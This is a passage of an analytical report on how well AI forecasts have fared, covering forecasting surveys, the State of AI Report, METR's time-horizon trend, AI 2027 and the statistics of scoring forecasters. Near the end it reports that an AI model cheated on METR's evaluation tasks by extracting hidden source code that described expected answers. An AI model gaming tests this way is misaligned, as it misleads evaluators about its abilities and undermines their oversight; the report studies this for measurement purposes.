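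Some respondents may also have confused annualized revenue with revenue for the whole year, which is lower when a company is growing fast. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had misread the question this way. She doubted that it changed her answer of about $17 billion, because she had multiplied the starting figure by the growth she expected. Epoch AI found the same confusion in only two of 33 written explanations, although 22 were too vague to tell. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the result, the worst figure for any question.

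The forecast for public concern, by contrast, was too high. The polling company Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem. Most respondents to AI Digest's survey expected the share naming technology to rise sharply, and some thought job losses would push it above 5%, but it hardly changed. A forecast of no change would have been off by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the median forecast.

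This is a narrow measure of concern, since a person can worry a great deal about AI and still name inflation first. The result shows AI did not displace other problems at the top of people's lists.

### The 2026 round

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026, with answers due by 25 January. The new questions cover benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and "uplift" (how much AI helps the people who use it). The organisers can't resolve most of them until the year ends. Lifland is again both an organiser and a forecaster. In the 2025 round, he resolved the questions and chose the scoring method while also submitting forecasts, so he kept his name off the leaderboard.

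Cotra published her forecasts for 2026 separately. Her median forecast for the three companies' annualized revenue is $110 billion, and she gives a 60% chance that it will be between $60 billion and $300 billion. She calls the median roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the 2025 figure. She also expects the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem to reach 2%, as the median respondent wrongly forecast for 2025.

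Some of her other predictions will be harder to check. She is about 80% sure that AI will be able to do each of five things by the end of the year, such as organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, so she expects to get four right. Where a direct test would cost too much, she plans to rely on the opinion of friends who know the technology well.

### The State of AI Report

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the State of AI Report every autumn. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if partial hits get half credit.

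The report's ten most recent predictions did worst on the strict measure, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its breakdown by subject covers only the 59 predictions made from 2018 to 2024. With half credit for partial hits, those predictions were most accurate on what AI companies would do (75%) and least accurate on investment and geopolitics (38% each), though these two categories had only four predictions each.

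None of the predictions came with a probability, so the hit rate means little without some idea of how hard they were. Benaich and his colleagues argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the events were unlikely, such as one specific company buying another within a year. This is a fair point, and a forecaster who got half of such predictions right would be very good. But someone who predicted that none of the 69 events would happen would have been right about 36 of them on the strict count, slightly more than the report.

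The predictions also vary a lot in difficulty. The list in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes some impressive hits, such as the 2024 forecast that an open model would overtake OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, which the Chinese company DeepSeek soon achieved. But at least four of the 33 hits were predictions that something would not happen or would stay much the same. One was that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019; the leader, Waymo, drove about 1.5 million. Another was that Nvidia's competitors would not significantly weaken its position.

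The authors grade their own work and advise readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion. Some of the full hits deserve it as well:

- The 2021 report predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the record of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The model it cited scored 89.53% with about a fifth.
- In 2023 the authors predicted an AI-generated song in the top ten of a major chart. Their evidence was a song that had already appeared and another that reached number 27 in Germany.
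- They promise never to edit a prediction, yet they note that the next report broadened one about a company that "acquires" a chip business to "acquires or builds".
- In another case they counted "progress in this direction" as a hit, although the prediction was that AI agents would surpass human performance in complex games.

A stricter grader could mark these four as misses, which would lower the hit rate from 48% to 42%. The report also, oddly, gives half credit to a prediction of an investigation that had not happened, on the grounds that there was "still time", and to a claim about the November 2026 US elections before anyone had voted. Still, readers can find these problems only because the report prints a reason beside every verdict.

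Many of the failed predictions were too early. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this didn't happen until about 2022. One of the nine predictions for 2027 may be impossible to grade because it says only "AGI 2027".

### What forecasters missed

Benchmark forecasts became more accurate. Forecasters greatly underestimated progress in the contests of 2021 and 2022, while forecasts in AI Digest's survey for 2025 were close to the actual results. Forecasters may have learned from earlier surprises, but the groups were also different, and people who follow AI Digest tend to expect fast progress. The difference between groups probably does not explain all of the improvement, because respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after 2030 made lower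 benchmark forecasts but were about as accurate as the others.

Outside the laboratory, some forecasts were too low and others too high. AI revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast, while the forecast for public concern was 3.2 times the result. The State of AI Report's financial predictions also missed in both directions. It predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fade, but investment more than doubled, from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. It also predicted that the market value of ASML, which makes machines for producing chips, would reach $500 billion within a year, but the value was about $165 billion at the end of that period.

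Epoch AI suggests that forecasters do worse on real-world effects because they have less data to extrapolate. That could explain the errors on revenue, which private companies disclose only occasionally, but not those on public concern, since Gallup publishes a figure every month and the simplest extrapolation would have been nearly right. Forecasters who spend much of their time thinking about AI may have assumed that the public would soon do the same.

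## How have trend extrapolations and detailed scenarios fared?

The best-known trend for extrapolating AI's abilities is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Some forecasters have instead combined several trends in a model or written detailed scenarios with dates, and AI companies have announced goals for their own systems.

### METR's time-horizon trend

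METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon at 50% success had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 60 minutes. It released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November, 273 days later. If the trend had continued from the first model, the horizon by then would have been:

> 60 × 2^(273 ÷ 207) = 150 minutes

METR's January 2026 table gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an uncertainty interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Extrapolating the trend gave about half that, an error of 170 minutes. Assuming no change would have given an error of 260 minutes, so the trend's error was 35% smaller (a skill of 35%).

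In March 2026 METR corrected its estimates, lowering the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would bring the estimate for Opus 4.5 down to 256 minutes and the bottom of its interval to 136 minutes, just below the 150 minutes that the trend implied. Progress still looks faster than the old trend, but the evidence for this is weaker.

This isn't quite a failed forecast by METR, which had published a doubling time and not a prediction for November 2025. Its paper had also suggested that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. The result depends on the choice of trend, too. METR's January table gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, and growth at that rate from 60 minutes would have produced about 500 minutes by late November, which is too high. (Nobody could have used that exact rate in February 2025, because METR calculated it partly from later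 models.)

Others who extrapolated in early 2025 were also too cautious. In March 2025, Todd estimated what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026. Two months before the end of that period, he concluded in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that he had underestimated the pace of progress.

METR's tasks are mostly ones whose results a computer can check, and the horizon varies greatly by type of task, so a horizon of 320 minutes doesn't mean that an AI system can do half of the five-hour jobs in an office. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is around 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are especially easy and cheap to check. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, it is a half to a third as long as METR's. A horizon of 10 hours on METR's tasks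 would then correspond to about 200 hours on the first kind and three to five hours on the second. The Redwood researcher, who follows these measurements closely, had expected the horizon on the easily checked tasks to be only about four times longer.

Critics say we can learn little about real work from the trend. OpenAI has published data on the length of research tasks its systems can complete inside the company at 80% success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that this length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied, and that the gap is widening. Redwood had found no sign that the gap for ordinary company work was growing quickly. Five months of data from one company can't settle the question, but they are closer to what most people want to know than METR's original tasks are.

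METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, partly because it could no longer measure the best models' horizons reliably. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes this update and also covers work that requires judgment. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Extrapolating the original trend to all intellectual work would have overestimated progress on tasks like these, even though the trend underestimated progress in coding.

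### The biological-anchors model

METR's trend has one input. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built a model with several, to estimate when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She first estimated how much computing the training would require by comparing it with processes in nature. These "biological anchors" ranged from roughly 10²⁴ calculations, for what a human brain does between birth and adulthood, to roughly 10⁴¹ for the whole of evolution. She then projected how much computing developers would be able to use:

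> effective computing = money spent × calculations per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report "Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors" estimated a 50% chance that by about 2050 developers could afford enough computation to train transformative AI. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

Nobody can score those dates yet, but the inputs are easier to check. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, compared them with what had happened. He found that Cotra had been close on spending and on calculations per dollar, so she had more or less foreseen the huge investment in data centers. She had left out the growing length of training runs and greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Her model had their efficiency growing by about 30% a year, whereas Alexander put the actual rate at 200%.

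This error outweighs the successes because growth compounds. Over five years, the two rates give:

> at 30% a year: 1.3⁵ = 3.7 times more efficient
>
> at 200% a year: 3⁵ = 243 times more efficient

At the model's rate, reaching the second figure would have taken about 21 years.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of how much less computing researchers needed each year to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one. Cotra had said she was least sure of this input and had rounded it down when others might have rounded it up. Her model bore out critics' warning that a complicated model could depend on one or two such guesses.

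The comparison doesn't test the anchors. GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, more than the estimate for a human brain during childhood, and did not produce transformative AI. But Cotra had given that anchor little weight, and the larger ones will remain untested for years. If the anchors are too low, the faster progress in algorithms may not bring transformative AI any sooner than she expected.

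### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of AI through 2026. OpenAI hired him the following year. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, partly to write the sequel that became *AI 2027*.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario got many things wrong, but credits it with foreseeing that models would reason step by step in writing, that developers would use more computing power for each answer, that the United States would restrict chip exports, and that training runs would cost $100 million. These were impressive predictions for 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* goes further, comparing the scenario to "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed.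 Alexander writes that blog, so this praise comes from Kokotajlo's co-author.

Kokotajlo's scenario was wrong about the timing of some advances and some of AI's effects on society. In the scenario, AI matched human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked among the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. Kokotajlo also expected AI to make propaganda much more powerful, but later acknowledged that it had been less effective than he feared.

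The scenario gave no probabilities and few criteria for judging it, so these verdicts are mostly impressions. There is also no good baseline, because nobody asked other people who followed AI closely to write their own scenarios. The closest comparison is Steinhardt's contest, which opened in the same month. Its forecasters greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. They were answering different questions, but their errors suggest that fast progress from language models was harder to foresee in 2021 than it seems now.

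### What AI 2027 claimed

Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional US company, OpenBrain, automates coding in early 2027 and uses its AI systems to speed up AI research, which leads to superintelligence by the end of that year. The story has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race.

It is harder to say how much of AI 2027 was a forecast. The scenario gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", but also describes itself as one of many possible futures. In a note added that November, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely for AGI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that each added detail made the whole story less likely to come true, but that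 he thought it valuable to work through specific hypotheses. If 2028 arrives without superintelligence, the scenario will therefore have been wrong, but this won't show that its writers were badly calibrated.

### The pace-of-progress measure

Instead of marking every prediction true or false, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. One way to calculate it is:

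> pace = time the scenario took to reach a level ÷ time reality took to reach it

For example, in the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, less than three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so it took more than twice as long as predicted.

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of repairs to real software, was one of the clearest misses. The scenario started from a best score of 72% and predicted 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points. By the project's count the best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. If the scenario's score rose in a straight line, it would have passed 74.5% after about a fifth of the time:

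> (74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72) = 2.5 ÷ 13 = 0.19

By contrast, the forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the prediction remarkably close. It credited Opus 4.1 with 80% in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% at the end of September. The higher scores are probably those Anthropic reported for models that made several attempts at each problem and submitted the best one. A score of 80% would make the pace 0.62 instead of 0.19. Because the predicted gain was only 13 points, each extra point on the test raises the pace by almost 0.08.

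### How 65% can become 84%

The AI Futures Project concluded in February 2026 that progress on the measurable predictions for 2025 was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. It reached this figure by sorting 15 predictions into categories, such as computing power and company finances, and combining the category results. Taking each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

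The difference comes largely from computing power, which accounts for 7 of the 15 predictions and was mostly on schedule. It determines almost half of the result if every prediction counts equally, but much less if every category does. The project preferred the lower figure because it considers computing power less informative than measures of what AI can do. That is a sensible reason, and the choice made the project's own scenario look worse. But the project had not announced any weights when it published the scenario, so others could choose different ones to make it look better or worse.

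*AI 2027* included a graph predicting how the coding horizon at 80% success would grow, but the graph contained an error. It should have shown a central curve from the project's model. The actual horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve and 1.04 times the pace of the central curve. The 0.66 figure is fairer for judging the track record, because forecasters should be held to what they published, but 1.04 is more useful for judging whether the model works.

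The project also judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace. The scenario correctly predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but few people would use them, and that coding agents would become much more valuable. Some other predictions were easy to get right. For example, the project admits that its description of how developers train models to follow written rules was already true in April 2025. The scenario was wrong about the race between companies. In it, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the real leader was at most about two months ahead.

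### The disagreement over uplift

The lowest result was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. A review on the blog Second Thoughts called this the most important part of the scenario and noted that the project had put its pace at only 17%. The scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development, so a failure here would matter more than a benchmark score that arrives late.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that 17% gave the wrong impression. After publishing the scenario, they had decided that uplift in April 2025 was lower than they first thought. Some invented numbers show how this affects the measure. Suppose the scenario had AI research running at 1.3 times its normal speed at the start and 1.6 times by early 2026. Later evidence suggests that the true figures were 1.1 and 1.35. Uplift then grew by 0.25, almost as much as the predicted 0.3. But a grader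 who keeps the original starting point gets:

> (1.35 − 1.3) ÷ (1.6 − 1.3) = 0.05 ÷ 0.3 = 0.17

Their explanation is convincing about the speed of change, but the scenario was still wrong about where AI stood on the day it was published. That is a strange error, and it shows how little anyone knew about uplift.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding still vary widely. A METR experiment with early-2025 tools found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. A later METR study suggested that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported a coding speed-up of about four times in April 2026, and in informal polls that October some of their estimates reached 12 times. Research speeds up less than coding does, because researchers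 still have to wait for experiments to run.

### Updates during 2026

The AI Futures Project's own forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, gave new dates for an "automated coder", an AI system so good that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded that METR's horizon was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half, and coding agents had become much more popular. The project revised its dates in both directions, as one would hope from forecasters who respond to evidence, whereas the AI Impacts surveys moved in one direction each time.

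In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised their estimate of real progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. They had changed the list of predictions since February, so the increase does not show that progress had sped up by that much. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 computing predictions. They also started grading uplift inside companies separately from uplift for the public.

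The scenario's chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", did worse than the one before it. In it, the Chinese government combines the country's AI projects and prioritizes computing power, but Lifland and his co-authors saw no sign of this. Their biggest numerical error was on how prominent AI would become among the public's concerns. A survey showed that its prominence had hardly changed. AI seemed much more prominent to them, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. A reader replied that he trusted the survey more than the impressions of people who work on AI, and he is surely right about that. Another objection was that public awareness shouldn't count toward the pace, because worrying about AI doesn't make it improve faster.

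The largest change came in November. METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, and its main estimate was that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of this 0.9 increase, which means that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

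Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Nine months earlier, the scenario had done worst on uplift. Neither Lifland nor Kokotajlo had expected this. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave such an acceleration less than a 4% chance of happening by November. If METR is right, that forecast gets a Brier score above 0.92 and a log loss above 3.2. Every team member who gave a forecast now expects an AI system that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

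The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the size of the change suggests. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure between 1.3 and 3, and the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the forecasts needed to move earlier but puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks forecasters should have made much of this change months before, because the companies were already describing the acceleration.

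### The predictions due at the end of 2026

In its February review, the AI Futures Project listed several figures that it would check at the end of the year.

| Measure | Figure for the end of 2026 | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $55 billion | Apparently passed. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic had exceeded $65 billion. |
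| Value of the leading company | $2.5 trillion | Not settled. In September OpenAI was seeking investment at about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. |
| Speed-up of AI software research from AI | 1.9 times | Disputed. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers overall progress, which also depends on computing power. |
| Coding horizon at 80% success | About three working weeks | Hard to measure, because few existing tests contain tasks this long. |

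Two of these figures are less definite than they look. When a reader asked about the $2.5 trillion, Lifland checked the scenario and found that it seemed to give $3 trillion for December. The three-week horizon comes from the project's original model. If progress matches the pace of *AI 2027*, the newer model gives a horizon of about a year by the same date, roughly 17 times as long, so a result of two months would be well ahead of the original forecast but far behind the newer one.

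The scenario's most accurate prediction so far is about revenue. It predicted that OpenAI's revenue would reach $18 billion by late 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. AI Digest's respondents made a much larger error on revenue. The year-end results won't show whether the scenario's main claim is right. The project expected that nobody could be very confident by then whether the rapid takeoff would begin in 2027.

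### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might totally fail to meet them. He gave dates but no probabilities, and no test for whether a system qualified as an intern.

OpenAI declared the first goal met on 6 September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that works under human direction and completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. The definition is modest, because the intern doesn't have to think of a good question or notice that a project isn't worth finishing.

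The evidence came from OpenAI's own measurements. Agents completed real research tasks inside the company, but people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours, the technology news site Help Net Security reported. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't rule out the claim, but it makes it hard to tell how much the agent contributed to each success, especially on tasks of several days, where more can go wrong.

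Naam's analysis gives another reason for doubt, since OpenAI's agents improved slowly when they had to succeed at tasks 80% of the time. An employer might reasonably expect that much reliability from an intern. METR's finding that models could not design useful tests of AI is weaker evidence that OpenAI missed its goal, because designing a test from scratch is not a well-defined task. OpenAI probably met the goal on time under its own definition, but someone who took "research intern" to mean a junior colleague could fairly say that it did not.

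Todd's review suggests that company leaders have generally been somewhat too optimistic. He found that a good rule would have been to expect anything they promised in six months to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters made a larger error by underestimating how fast AI would progress. But company leaders, unlike superforecasters in a tournament, often decide what counts as success, as OpenAI did here.

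## Why is it hard to judge a forecaster on so few resolved AI questions?

Most forecasters' records on AI depend on a handful of outcomes. The 2022 tournament produced four results on AI, AI Digest's survey for 2025 covered five benchmarks, and the Olympiad bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano was a single question. With so few outcomes, luck can easily make a forecaster look better than a more skilled one.

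### How many questions it takes

Suppose Gail and Henry answer the same questions, and in the long run Gail's average Brier score is 0.05 better than Henry's. That is a useful advantage, slightly larger than the Metaculus community's advantage over always answering 50% on the site's yes-or-no AI questions. But on a single question, the gap between their scores can be much larger, in either direction. If Gail says 75% and Henry says 50%, her score is 0.19 better than his if the event happens and 0.31 worse if it doesn't.

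Suppose also that the question-by-question difference between their scores has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the average) of 0.25. The number of questions needed to detect Gail's advantage is then:

> n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.25 ÷ 0.05)² = 14² = 196

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%. If Gail and Henry were equally good, luck would produce a gap large enough to be significant one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real gap of 0.05 four times out of five.

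The test would need 49 questions to detect a gap of 0.10 and 784 to detect a gap of 0.025. By mid-2025, 38 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. With that many, the test would detect a gap of 0.05 only about 23% of the time. The tournament used a different score, so this is a rough guide, but its tie between superforecasters and domain experts is only weak evidence that the two groups are equally good.

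Checking calibration takes about as many forecasts. Suppose the events that a forecaster gives a 60% chance happen 70% of the time. A test with the same significance and power needs about 180 such forecasts to detect the difference. Most rows of Carla's calibration table had only 20 forecasts.

Results from real contests vary as much as these figures suggest. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports four quarterly contests between AI forecasting bots and professional human forecasters. The bots did worse every time, but their estimated deficit ranged from 8.9 to 20 points. In the last quarter of 2024, the 95% interval ran from the bots being 18.8 points behind to 1 point ahead, so someone who saw only that quarter could not have ruled out a tie.

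Organisers can get more questions by generating them automatically from public statistics, as ForecastBench does. But most of these questions are about regularly measured quantities, such as prices and temperatures, so the answers reveal little about a person's judgment of AI.

### One model, many results

The calculation for Gail and Henry assumes that the questions are independent, which AI questions rarely are. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o3 model set simultaneous records on SWE-bench Verified (71.7%, up from 55%) and FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that scores on the five benchmarks in AI Digest's survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability. A forecaster who expects one unusually strong model can therefore do well on all five.

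Statisticians convert related questions into an equivalent number of independent ones:

> effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of questions and *r* is the correlation between any two of them, measured on the differences between the forecasters' scores. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.3 give:

> 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 20 ÷ 6.7 = 3.0

These 20 questions provide only as much information about Gail and Henry as three independent ones. Henry would come out ahead by luck about 19% of the time with 20 independent questions, but roughly 36% of the time with three.

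Adding similar questions hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent questions can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. Matching 196 independent questions would take about 66 unrelated groups of 20, or about 1,300 questions. The four AI results from the 2022 tournament would count as about two independent questions.

Nobody has measured the correlation for most sets of AI questions, so 0.3 is only an illustration. A grader can avoid guessing it by counting all the questions that one model settled as a single result, but this leaves a very small sample. Organisers can also spread their questions over several years and over subjects that move separately, such as chip exports, company revenue and public opinion. That takes longer, and a broad mixture may hide differences in how well people forecast AI, as it did in 2022.

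### Which forecasts get scored

If 64 people each guess the answers to six yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all six right. If only that person becomes known as a forecaster, readers will see an excellent record and have no way of knowing about the other 63. Luu chose Yegge and Caplan, whom he remembered as accurate, so he may also have picked forecasters who were lucky.

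People who make many public predictions also count more than those who make few. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) used 95 predictions from fewer than 95 people. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, lists five people who appear at least twice, including Kurzweil and the robotics researchers Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec. Their entries make up a little over 10% of the data. Counting each person once would give more weight to people who made fewer predictions, but a grader would then have to decide which of Kurzweil's dates to keep.

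Institutions disappear from the record too. The Future of Humanity Institute has closed and the RAND Forecasting Initiative has ended, but both left texts that people can still check. A group that made poor forecasts might delete its website and escape grading, or keep operating but stop putting dates on its forecasts.

Whoever chooses the questions decides which beliefs get tested. According to Epoch AI, AI Digest's questions suit a worldview like that of *AI 2027*, in which automating AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. People who expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean will do equally well on the benchmark questions. For example, Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree largely about how closely benchmark progress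 tracks progress towards AGI.

The fairest method is to choose the forecasters and questions in advance, then publish every result. Japan's government comes close by checking how the topics in its old surveys turned out, but it has to wait about 20 years and then pay people to assess technologies that many readers no longer care about. Sceptics and enthusiasts could also each write half of the questions, but they would first have to find events they disagree about, which Yudkowsky and Christiano found difficult.

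### When the measure fails

One of the clearest misses in *AI 2027* was its forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. A model solves a problem if its repair passes tests it can't see. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

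About 82 of the 500 problems were therefore faulty. If no model could solve those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, below both the 85% that *AI 2027* predicted and the median forecast of 88% in AI Digest's survey. The forecasters might then have judged AI's abilities correctly and overestimated the score only because of the faulty problems.

But models did solve some of the faulty problems. Before the audit, Epoch AI had found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, and doubted that flaws were holding the best scores near 80%. Some models had probably seen the answers in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible, and that Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could also recall details of published fixes. Because faulty tests lowered the scores and leaked answers raised them, nobody knows what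 the models would have scored on a fair test.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct repairs, while others accepted incomplete ones. A forecaster who had followed OpenAI's advice would have had to change benchmarks twice.

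In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the test's problems. The following month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a new version of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The most accurate forecast in AI Digest's survey was for a FrontierMath score from the uncorrected test. The forecast still counts as accurate because the question was about the published score, but it is weaker evidence that the forecasters understood how good AI was at mathematics.

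For METR's time horizon, the difficulty was deciding what to count as success. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, sometimes cheated on METR's tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its horizon at 50% success in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
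| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None stated |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Suppose someone had forecast that an AI system's horizon would pass 24 hours by the middle of 2026, and the outcome depended on GPT-5.6 Sol. The forecast would be wrong under the standard method and right under either alternative. The question writer could have specified the standard method, but would then have scored people on a number that METR doesn't consider robust.

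Question writers can partly protect themselves by specifying the version of a test, a fallback, and a rule in case the test's publisher disowns the result. OpenAI abolished a risk category, which shows why such a rule is useful. But long criteria take more effort to write and read, and no writer can anticipate every problem.

Better measures would help more, but they are expensive. OpenAI suggests having experts write problems privately and trained reviewers grade the solutions, and acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. In mathematics, a computer can do the grading. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. There were no existing answers to leak, although someone could still translate a problem into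 Lean incorrectly. The best of five systems, GPT-6 Astra, scored 3%, or about two problems. Testing one system can cost about $20,000, at a budget of $300 a problem, and the method doesn't work for tasks whose results a computer can't check.

Forecasters can also predict the result of an experiment. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts of a randomized trial in which the research group Active Site tested whether access to language models helped novices do molecular biology in a laboratory. The result of such a trial is closer to a real-world effect than a benchmark score, but trials are slow, and companies may have replaced the models before the results are out.

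### Reading the question differently

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed. They measured progress by "effective compute", which, as in Cotra's model, combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much to reach a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

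The forecasters estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. The median was 20% for experts and 8% for superforecasters. When both groups assumed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. This suggests that the two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would become that capable, and less about what would follow.

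The participants' written explanations make this less certain. METR saw signs that some people had interpreted the concepts differently, despite careful work on the definitions. Experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided about that. If the two groups had different events in mind, part of the gap between 20% and 8% may come from that difference rather than from their expectations for AI.

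A short description of the question can change its meaning. In one passage, METR describes the acceleration as fitting the previous three years of progress, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, into each year. That period differs from 2018–2024, and AI may not have improved at the same rate in both.

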